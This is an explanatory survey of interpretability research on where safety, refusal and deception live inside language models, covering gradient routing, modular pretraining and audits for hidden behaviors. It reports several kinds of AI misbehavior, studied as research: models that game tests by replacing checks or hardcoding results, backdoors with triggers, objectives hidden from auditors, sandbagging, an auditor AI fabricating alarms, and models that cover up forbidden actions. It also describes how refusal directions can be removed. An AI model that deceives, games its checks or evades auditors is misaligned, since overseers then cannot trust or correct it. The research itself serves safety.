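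*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examines both weights and activations, and argues more generally that safety has no linear subspace of its own. (A subspace is the set of all mixtures of some given directions.) Fairly specific safety neurons could still exist, because neurons with different functions can write along overlapping directions. Removing those neurons would then disrupt other functions less than removing the directions.

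The 11 categories of refusal share a core of features, which is the most direct reason to doubt that refusal has parts of its own. If a model uses the same features to decline a dangerous request and to say that it lacks an ability, removing them could make it claim abilities it doesn't have. Tests of math and image questions would be unlikely to reveal this, because they rarely require a model to say it can't do something.

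## Whether training gives a function its own components

Developers usually train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. This later training could build new components for refusal or change how the model uses existing ones. If it mostly reuses existing components, they probably serve other functions too, which would help explain why refusal overlaps with those functions.

### The neurons that safety training changes most

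Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma from before and after safety training. For each MLP neuron, they measured how much its activation changed:

$S_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } (a_i^{before} - a_i^{after})^2}$

The average is over the tokens of many replies. The 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which the paper calls safety neurons, made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the neurons, depending on the model.

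They then let the earlier version of each model write replies. Before each new token, they ran the safety-trained version on the same text and copied the activations of its safety neurons into the earlier version. The replies became almost as safe as those of the safety-trained model, while copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The paper's main claim is that about 5% of neurons can restore over 90% of safety performance. The paper's later version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports about 5%.

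The 90% figure depends on how we measure the effect of patching. Another model scored the replies for harm, with lower scores for safer replies. On the main test, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with the copied activations, and −13.6 after safety training. The patched score is 93% of the final score, but the score before training was already 60% of it, so patching closed only 81% of the gap. It closed nearly all of the gap in the other two models. On a different set of harmful requests, it closed 71% to 82% of the gap.

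The copied activations also carry the effects of computation in other neurons. Suppose safety training changes an early neuron that isn't among the 20,000, and this changes the activation of a late neuron that is. Copying the late neuron's activation also transfers the effect of the change to the early neuron. So these neurons are enough to pass safe behavior on to the rest of the model, but they may not be enough to compute it.

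### Whether those neurons existed before safety training

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are already common in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and that safety training uses them. Copying these neurons' activations from safety-trained models into base models made the base models much safer. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, more than 95% of the safety neurons were the same each time.

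But the training method made this conclusion almost inevitable. It froze the model's original weights and learned only a multiplier for each neuron's activation, so it could make a neuron more or less active but couldn't change what the neuron detects or what it writes to the residual stream. The researchers chose this method so that the neurons would keep their meanings, and they acknowledge that they don't know what happens when training can change all the weights, as it often can in practice. The experiment is good evidence that a model can become much safer by reusing its existing neurons, but weak evidence that ordinary safety training creates no new ones.

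The safety neurons, which explained most of the change in safety, would also have been hard to find from the words they promote. The top neurons promote foods, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) started from neurons with a clearer meaning, whose output vectors closely matched a probe for toxic language. Setting these neurons to their post-training activations accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity.

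The safety neurons aren't specific to safety. Chen and colleagues trained separate copies of each model to be more helpful, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also among those that changed most in safety training. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons from a helpful model into a safe one, the safe model became more helpful and less safe. This fits the theory of mixed selectivity, in which one population of neurons supports several functions through different patterns of activity. As a result, changing the neurons for one function disturbs the other.

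The 5% figure also depends on the search method. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used a different method and found safety neurons that held less than 1% of the model's parameters. Most were in the attention layers, which Chen and colleagues didn't search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also used further training to try to separate these neurons from the ones that support general abilities. If developers can do this reliably, they could decide where a function goes instead of searching for it.

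### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let labels on the data decide which weights each example can change. In simplified form, the update to a weight $\theta_j$ after an example $x$ is

$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \, m_j(x) \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$

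where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. (The 2024 method applies the mask to the error signal as it travels back through chosen layers, rather than to each weight.)

One experiment used a model with 28 million parameters that learned from children's stories. The goal was to remove what it knew about forests:

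1. The researchers added new neurons to some of the layers.
2. They trained the model on all the stories. On selected words in stories that mentioned trees or forests, they restricted learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new ones would learn the material.
3. They deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

Leaving the forest stories out of training would be simpler, and it works better if all of them are labeled. But when some were unlabeled, a model trained on the remaining data still learned about forests from them, and gradient routing removed more of the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues attribute gradient routing's advantage to an effect they call absorption. The new neurons are active on every story, so once they have learned to predict words about forests, the unlabeled stories produce smaller errors and the other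 neurons learn less from them.

Absorption also seems to extend to related topics. In a larger model, the researchers routed updates for the word "California" into one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not routed.

The separation was much messier in a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on general web text. The whole model had come to depend on these neurons, so they were not specific to virology. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18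 higher than originally on dangerous biology but only 0.03 higher on general text. The deletion had therefore removed some knowledge of virology, but an auditor who tested the model right afterward would have seen only general damage.

### Selective gradient masking and its cost

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that prepares the model for the deletion. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, treating each article according to its label:

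| Label | Parts active during prediction | Weights the article can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Not biology | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved weights |
| None | All | All |

The researchers switch off the reserved part for some of the non-biology articles, so the model learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

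At any given level of general performance, this method removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of training, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were left out too. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what an ordinary model knows, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure.

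An ordinary model could match the gradient-masked model's performance on general text with about 5–6% less training compute. The toy models of superposition suggest why masking is less efficient. Ordinary training gives a feature its own dimension only when this lowers the loss, while gradient masking reserves space for biology whether or not it does.

The researchers measured leakage in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny models.

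*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a similar idea in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The models had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, a model performed about as it would have if that subject had been missing from its training data. When only half the data was labeled, an 800-million-parameter model with the modules removed did as well on those subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering out the labeled data instead produced a model that did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

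These modules hold subject knowledge learned during pretraining, whereas refusal mostly comes from later training. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would preserve or weaken the separation. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap a lot.

### Spreading safety across more neurons

A developer might want refusal to be spread through a model rather than kept in a removable module. Anyone who downloads an open model can alter it, and a refusal mechanism with its own small region would be easy to delete. In *SafeNeuron*, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to spread safety out by freezing the neurons already known to matter for it, so that further safety training has to use others.

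Backup components make refusal harder to remove, but also harder to audit completely. Suppose, for illustration, that any one of a model's refusal components is enough to make it refuse, and that a search finds each component with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An attacker who must find and remove every component succeeds 90% of the time if there is one, but only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time if there are 20. With 20 components, an auditor who wants a complete account of how the model refuses also has a 12% chance of finding them all.

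The same numbers apply to deception, but there the auditor is trying to remove every component. A developer would therefore want refusal spread out and deception confined to a few components. Ordinary training may not produce either arrangement. *How Alignment Routes* reports that single heads trigger refusal in small models, while bands of heads do so in larger ones. The mechanism may therefore become harder to remove and inspect as models grow, without anyone planning it.

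The theory of mixed selectivity implies that backups use up capacity, because identical copies of a neuron add no dimensions and so don't let the model compute anything new.

Using more neurons also doesn't guarantee better protection. If all those neurons write along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, an attacker can remove that direction without finding the neurons. The 12% figure applies only if an attacker has to disable each component separately.

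Evidence is mixed on whether freezing safety neurons preserves a model's safety during fine-tuning. In some experiments, freezing certain safety-critical components let a model stay safe while it learned new tasks. But *NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, reports that Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that freezing safety-critical neurons wasn't enough on its own to keep a model safe through further fine-tuning. This could happen because fine-tuning changes the inputs the frozen neurons receive from other neurons, or because it changes later layers so that they no longer use the frozen neurons' outputs.

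### Training with very few connections

A developer can also make functions easier to separate without choosing where they go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to predict Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

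The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

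The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main parts and the rest of the network. The other 32 could serve other functions, and some of the parts did respond to more than one thing in ordinary code, so even this circuit is not fully specific to its task.

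Understanding another circuit also allowed the researchers to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the model did start to close nested lists incorrectly when they were long. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An auditor would want similar predictions from a map of refusal, which might show which kinds of prompts would make refusal fail.

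*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Training sparse models requires far more compute than gradient masking. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Theory predicts roughly this trade-off, because a neuron with few connections can take part in few mixtures, and a network with purer neurons needs more of them to do the same work. Gao and colleagues think this approach will probably never produce a frontier model.

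They therefore also trained sparse models to imitate the internal activity of an ordinary model, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They suggest using this method on a narrow set of prompts about deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model, but they haven't tried it.

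### Separating deception without clean labels

Cloud and colleagues mention the capacity for deception as something developers might want to control, but routing requires labels. Someone can label an article as biology by reading it, but to label a reply as deceptive they would need to know what the model represents as true, and they are most likely to miss the most successful lies. The experiments with Spanish and with the four subject modules involved an easier problem, in which labels were missing at random.

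The 2024 paper includes a small test in which an agent could take advantage of missing labels. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and was supposed to reach a diamond rather than a ghost. It could see whether the supervisor would learn which one it reached. When the researchers penalized it for reaching the ghost, it learned to avoid ghosts when the supervisor could check and to go to nearby ghosts when the supervisor couldn't. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts, and the researchers could use only the diamond part. With labels available 5% of the time, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

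In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on language models that cheat to earn rewards. They froze a trained model and added two groups of new neurons, one permanent and one disposable. When a monitor flagged a reply as cheating, training on it could change only the disposable neurons. Training on other replies could change both groups. After training, the researchers deleted the disposable neurons.

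In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and also return the code that tested its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the rule that it must use each number once. The monitor could detect only replaced tests:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged replies | No replaced tests, but the model removed the rule in about 26% of replies |
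| New neurons without routing, one group deleted | Cheating in about 22% of replies |
| Routing, disposable neurons deleted | Almost no cheating of any kind |

With routing, this training also raised the share of problems the model solved in a version where cheating was impossible by about 16 percentage points.

This result doesn't show that the disposable neurons absorbed cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. Before the deletion, the model often replaced the test, which already earned the full reward, so it had little reason to discover the other ways to cheat. Undetected cheating appeared during training in some smaller experiments, and routing still reduced it. In one of these, a tiny model earned extra reward for adding "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Those two tricks are almost the same, but an obvious lie and a subtle one may have much less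 in common. Probes trained on fabrications often failed on other kinds of lies. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail if what the disposable neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't extend to undetected cheating.

The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on the honest examples cheated on about 30%. But this was a single training run. The researchers also chose at random which cheating examples to label, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a monitor consistently misses the subtlest cases.

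*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests a method that doesn't use labels on the training examples. The method uses pairs of artificial examples to initialize a group of new neurons in the direction of cheating, in the hope that they will absorb any cheating the model learns later. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while earlier work with labeled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

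Even perfect labels would have a limited effect if developers applied them only after pretraining. By then, a model can already have learned how people deceive one another from the novels and news in its pretraining data. In Ward and colleagues' design, that knowledge would stay in the frozen weights after developers deleted the disposable neurons.

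## What audits that inspect components have found and missed

Developers rarely confine a function to known parts during training, so an auditor usually has to start with a finished model and work out what its parts do. An auditor who inspects neurons first gets a description of each one and flags those that look suspicious. The auditor then changes the flagged neurons to see how the model's behavior responds, and decides what conclusions the results support. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. For example, if a neuron that helps a model deceive people has a harmless-looking description, the auditor won't flag it and so won't test it.

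Shone and Dunlap tried this kind of audit on open models in the second part of their work on neurons. For each neuron, they gathered the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description, and a reading from the J-lens, a tool that translates what a neuron adds to the residual stream into words the model might say. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked out the neurons relevant to a topic. The J-lens reading is meant to catch neurons whose descriptions cover only what activates them, such as one that adds "John" to the model's output.

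### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

The first test was whether neurons could detect harmful text without any training. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when labeled examples are scarce, as they are for strategic deception. However, good results on harmful text may not carry over to deception, because a lie can look exactly like an honest statement, whereas a request for a weapon is recognizably harmful from its text.

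Shone and Dunlap also steered the models by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods. Adding these vectors is therefore enough to produce the behavior, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses those neurons for it.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model, by pushing it up and then down and prompting the model with "Who are you?" About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) were claims to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron up produced a claim to be a smallpox virus. The strongest pushes were 1.25 times as large as the typical residual stream vector at that layer, far outside normal operation. An auditor who saw only the smallpox reply might conclude that the neuron controls the model's identity, when it may just add words about disease.

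### Finding what finetuning added

Auditors can also compare a finetuned model with the original model, neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had deliberately given bad behaviors, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular trigger. They found that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, so descriptions of the original model's neurons remain useful. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that safety training can work largely through existing neurons.

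凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a blind test of this approach. The researchers collected 68 adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify a model. Of these, 58 produced a hidden behavior and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviors identified |
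|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering, and neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This is an advantage of looking inside a model, because a behavioral test can't reveal a backdoor unless a prompt contains the trigger.

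The table doesn't show how well neuron readings work alone, because the auditor who had them could also steer. Steering added 21 percentage points and neuron readings added another 14, but the two tools may reveal many of the same behaviors. Neuron readings would then seem less useful than they are, because they were added second. Even the best-equipped auditor failed in a quarter of the audits.

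### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Auditors sometimes need to confirm that a model no longer has dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers use unlearning to remove this knowledge and usually check the result with an exam. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. According to 凤凰网, some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing a letter from A to D.

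The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. On questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first most of the time. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some blocked the answer near the output by amplifying neurons that are active on all text. These neurons became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active in one case. Other methods worked like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text triggered a disturbance in the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam worked in this second way.

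Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, would have looked fairly successful even on the stricter test, where the right answer ranked first only 32–47% of the time. But removing a single direction from these models' activations raised that rate to 72–84%. An auditor who stopped after the exam, or even after checking the probabilities, could have wrongly concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

The same could be true of the remaining models that did poorly on the stricter test. Shone and Dunlap conclude only that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Earlier evidence also suggests this. In 2024 Deeb and Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that the models couldn't have inferred from the first set. According to 凤凰网, accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

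### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The teams could use behavioral tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and some found useful clues in sparse autoencoder features. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of the success to samples of the training data. The one team without access to the data failed. The exercise is therefore good evidence that an audit can discover a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that inspecting components alone is enough.

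With only four teams and one model, it's also hard to tell how much each tool contributed. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model subtly favored Russia's interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team introduced each behavior through either documents that described it or chat transcripts that demonstrated it, then trained the models not to confess.

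The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It got ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three most effective tools needed no access to the model's internals:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
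| Asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

In all three cases, a helper model generated a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

Tools that examined or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. Steering a model toward honesty did the most harm, reducing overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

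Only one of these tools, sparse autoencoders, breaks activations into separate parts. It provided little benefit overall but helped with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this behavior in 1 of 16 investigations using ordinary chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder added. Features related to AI governance prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that needed no internal access revealed the same behavior 15 times.

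Another model cheated on coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder highlighted a relevant clue, features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and failed to find the cheating. An accurate description of a component helps only if the auditor can work out what it implies.

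These results are consistent with the 75% that Shone and Dunlap's auditor achieved, because that auditor was a much more capable model, could compare neurons before and after finetuning, and was tested on different hidden behaviors.

### Planted behaviors and ones that arise on their own

All of these audits looked for behaviors that researchers had deliberately introduced, usually by finetuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This kind of training can leave unusually clear traces. After a model is finetuned on thousands of documents about a single habit, its activations may reflect that habit even when the conversation is about something else.

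In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects whether audits find a habit. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One tool they tried was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' replies.

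Szablewski and colleagues also mixed examples of the habits into the data for a late stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise in practice. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those that learned the habits through finetuning afterward. The researchers expect behaviors that enter even earlier to be harder still to find, but they haven't tested this, and their models had only about a billion parameters.

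The tools also worked best when the auditor could compare the altered model with an earlier version. Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparison depends on having an earlier version too. If a behavior develops during a frontier model's main training, there may be no otherwise identical model that lacks it. The auditor could compare the finished model with an early checkpoint, but almost everything the model learned after that checkpoint would show up as a difference.

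Behaviors that arise on their own could be easier to find by direct questioning. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to disclose their behaviors, while a model that develops an unwanted behavior by accident might describe it when asked. But auditors can't count on this, especially if the behavior is deceptive.

Audits can also easily flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors raised false alarms and couldn't reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI to conduct audits. Under some reward schemes, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. They had to include models with nothing to find in the training to keep false alarms rare.

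### Screening 442,368 neurons

False alarms are a bigger problem when the auditor checks every neuron. Suppose 50 of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons matter for deception, and a test flags 90% of the neurons that matter and 1% of those that don't. The number of flagged neurons is about

$0.9 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 442{,}318 \approx 45 + 4{,}423 = 4{,}468$

Only about 1% of the flagged neurons are relevant. For half of them to be relevant, the test could flag only about one in 10,000 irrelevant neurons.

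The number of flags is also almost useless for telling whether the model has the function at all. If no neurons mattered, the test would still flag about 4,424 on average. If its false alarms are independent, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 66, so the extra 44 or so flags from a deceptive model would be too few to distinguish from chance variation.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The auditor can apply it only to the neurons that have already passed:

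| Tests passed | Real neurons left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 4,423 | 1% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 44 | 48% |
| 3 | 36 | 0.4 | 99% |

But the three tests probably tend to make mistakes on the same neurons. A neuron that responds to dishonest characters in novels might have a description that mentions lying, fire when the model reads about a fraud, and promote words like "lie". If 200 such neurons passed all three tests, only about 15% of the neurons on the final list would be true positives.

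Changing each flagged neuron and watching the model's behavior is a better second test because it depends less on the neuron's description. However, it can miss neurons that do contribute to the behavior, because other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

The 90% detection rate leaves five of the 50 neurons undetected on average. Those five may be enough to sustain some of the deceptive behavior after the auditor disables the rest.

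### Functions spread too thinly to find

The arithmetic above assumes that each important neuron has a large enough effect to stand out. That assumption often fails for facts in language models. In the first part of their work, according to ifeng.com, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

Suppose 1,000 neurons are each slightly more active when a model is deceptive, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Using one of these neurons to detect deception would give the right answer about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If an auditor compared each neuron's activity on 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate, the test would identify only about 5% of the 1,000 neurons.

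With about 2,600 replies of each kind, the same test would catch 90% of the real neurons. But auditors rarely have thousands of confirmed examples of strategic deception. Even if they did, the test would flag roughly 900 real neurons along with 4,400 false alarms, and changing any one of the real neurons might have no visible effect.

Adding the 1,000 neurons together gives a much clearer signal. If their normal variation is independent, the difference between honest and deceptive replies grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the noise grows only with its square root. The combined difference is therefore

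$0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 3.2$

standard deviations, which is enough to classify about 94% of replies correctly. In this case an audit of single neurons would find almost nothing, while a probe on the right direction would work well. (The auditor would still need examples to find that direction.)

### When an audit finds nothing

A successful audit can support a fairly specific claim about some components even if the auditor hasn't examined the rest of the model. For example, if silencing 40 neurons reduces deception on new prompts but silencing similar neurons doesn't, then those 40 neurons are part of a mechanism for deception.

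The claim that a model has no such mechanism is much harder to support, because it covers everything the auditor might have missed. How much an empty result should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit finds a hidden behavior that is really there. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has one, and let $s$ be the audit's success rate. If the audit never accuses a clean model, then after it finds nothing the probability is

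$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$

If $p = 20\%$, an audit that succeeds 75% of the time, like the one with neuron readings, would reduce it to about 6%. For the hardest type of model in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and an audit with that rate would reduce $p$ only to about 16%.

Both success rates come from planted behaviors, and nobody knows the rate for behaviors that arise on their own. If that rate is much lower, an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence that nothing is there. An auditor should therefore report how often the same procedure finds known problems planted in similar models in several ways. Without that information, "we found no deception neurons" could mean that the model has none or that the search missed them.

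### From complete explanations to monitors

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

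Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Anthropic's models have carried out unwanted cyberattacks and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so the company needs to investigate particular incidents. It also needs to monitor models without relying on what they write, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

One approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description preserved more information.

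Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its reply. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them. They could also succeed without seeing the training data, an improvement on the 2025 exercise, where the team without the data failed.

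An auditor can use the method without knowing which components matter. A description can show that information is decodable from an activation, but not which neurons put it there. That may be enough if the auditor only needs to detect a problem.

The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and tested whether the descriptions could reveal, for example, that a model had silently made something up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

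### The case for auditing more than components

The strongest argument for auditing directions is that a direction can capture the sum of many small contributions. In the example with 1,000 neurons, almost all the useful information was in the sum. One direction also mattered in the real unlearned models, where removing it brought back much of the missing knowledge.

Methods that use directions also have problems. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction from a probe designed to detect them. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but an auditor usually wouldn't know the trigger.

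Circuits matter because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model does with its output. In the exclusive-or example, a model could do the same task with a neuron that looked like a lying neuron or one that looked like an honesty neuron. Tracing where the neuron's inputs come from and where its output goes would show how the model uses it. Transplanted blocks of MLP weights also interact, which is another reason to study components together.

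Testing the whole model's behavior has a different advantage in that the auditor doesn't need a correct theory of how the model works. If a model tells a harmful lie during a test, the auditor can detect it without knowing whether it came from one neuron or a million. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which people or models look for failures.

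Behavioral tests can miss a backdoor if they never include its trigger, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An auditor can check the model's activations for signs that it has detected the test, then rerun the test with those signals suppressed. This could reveal a problem even if the auditor never finds the components that cause it.
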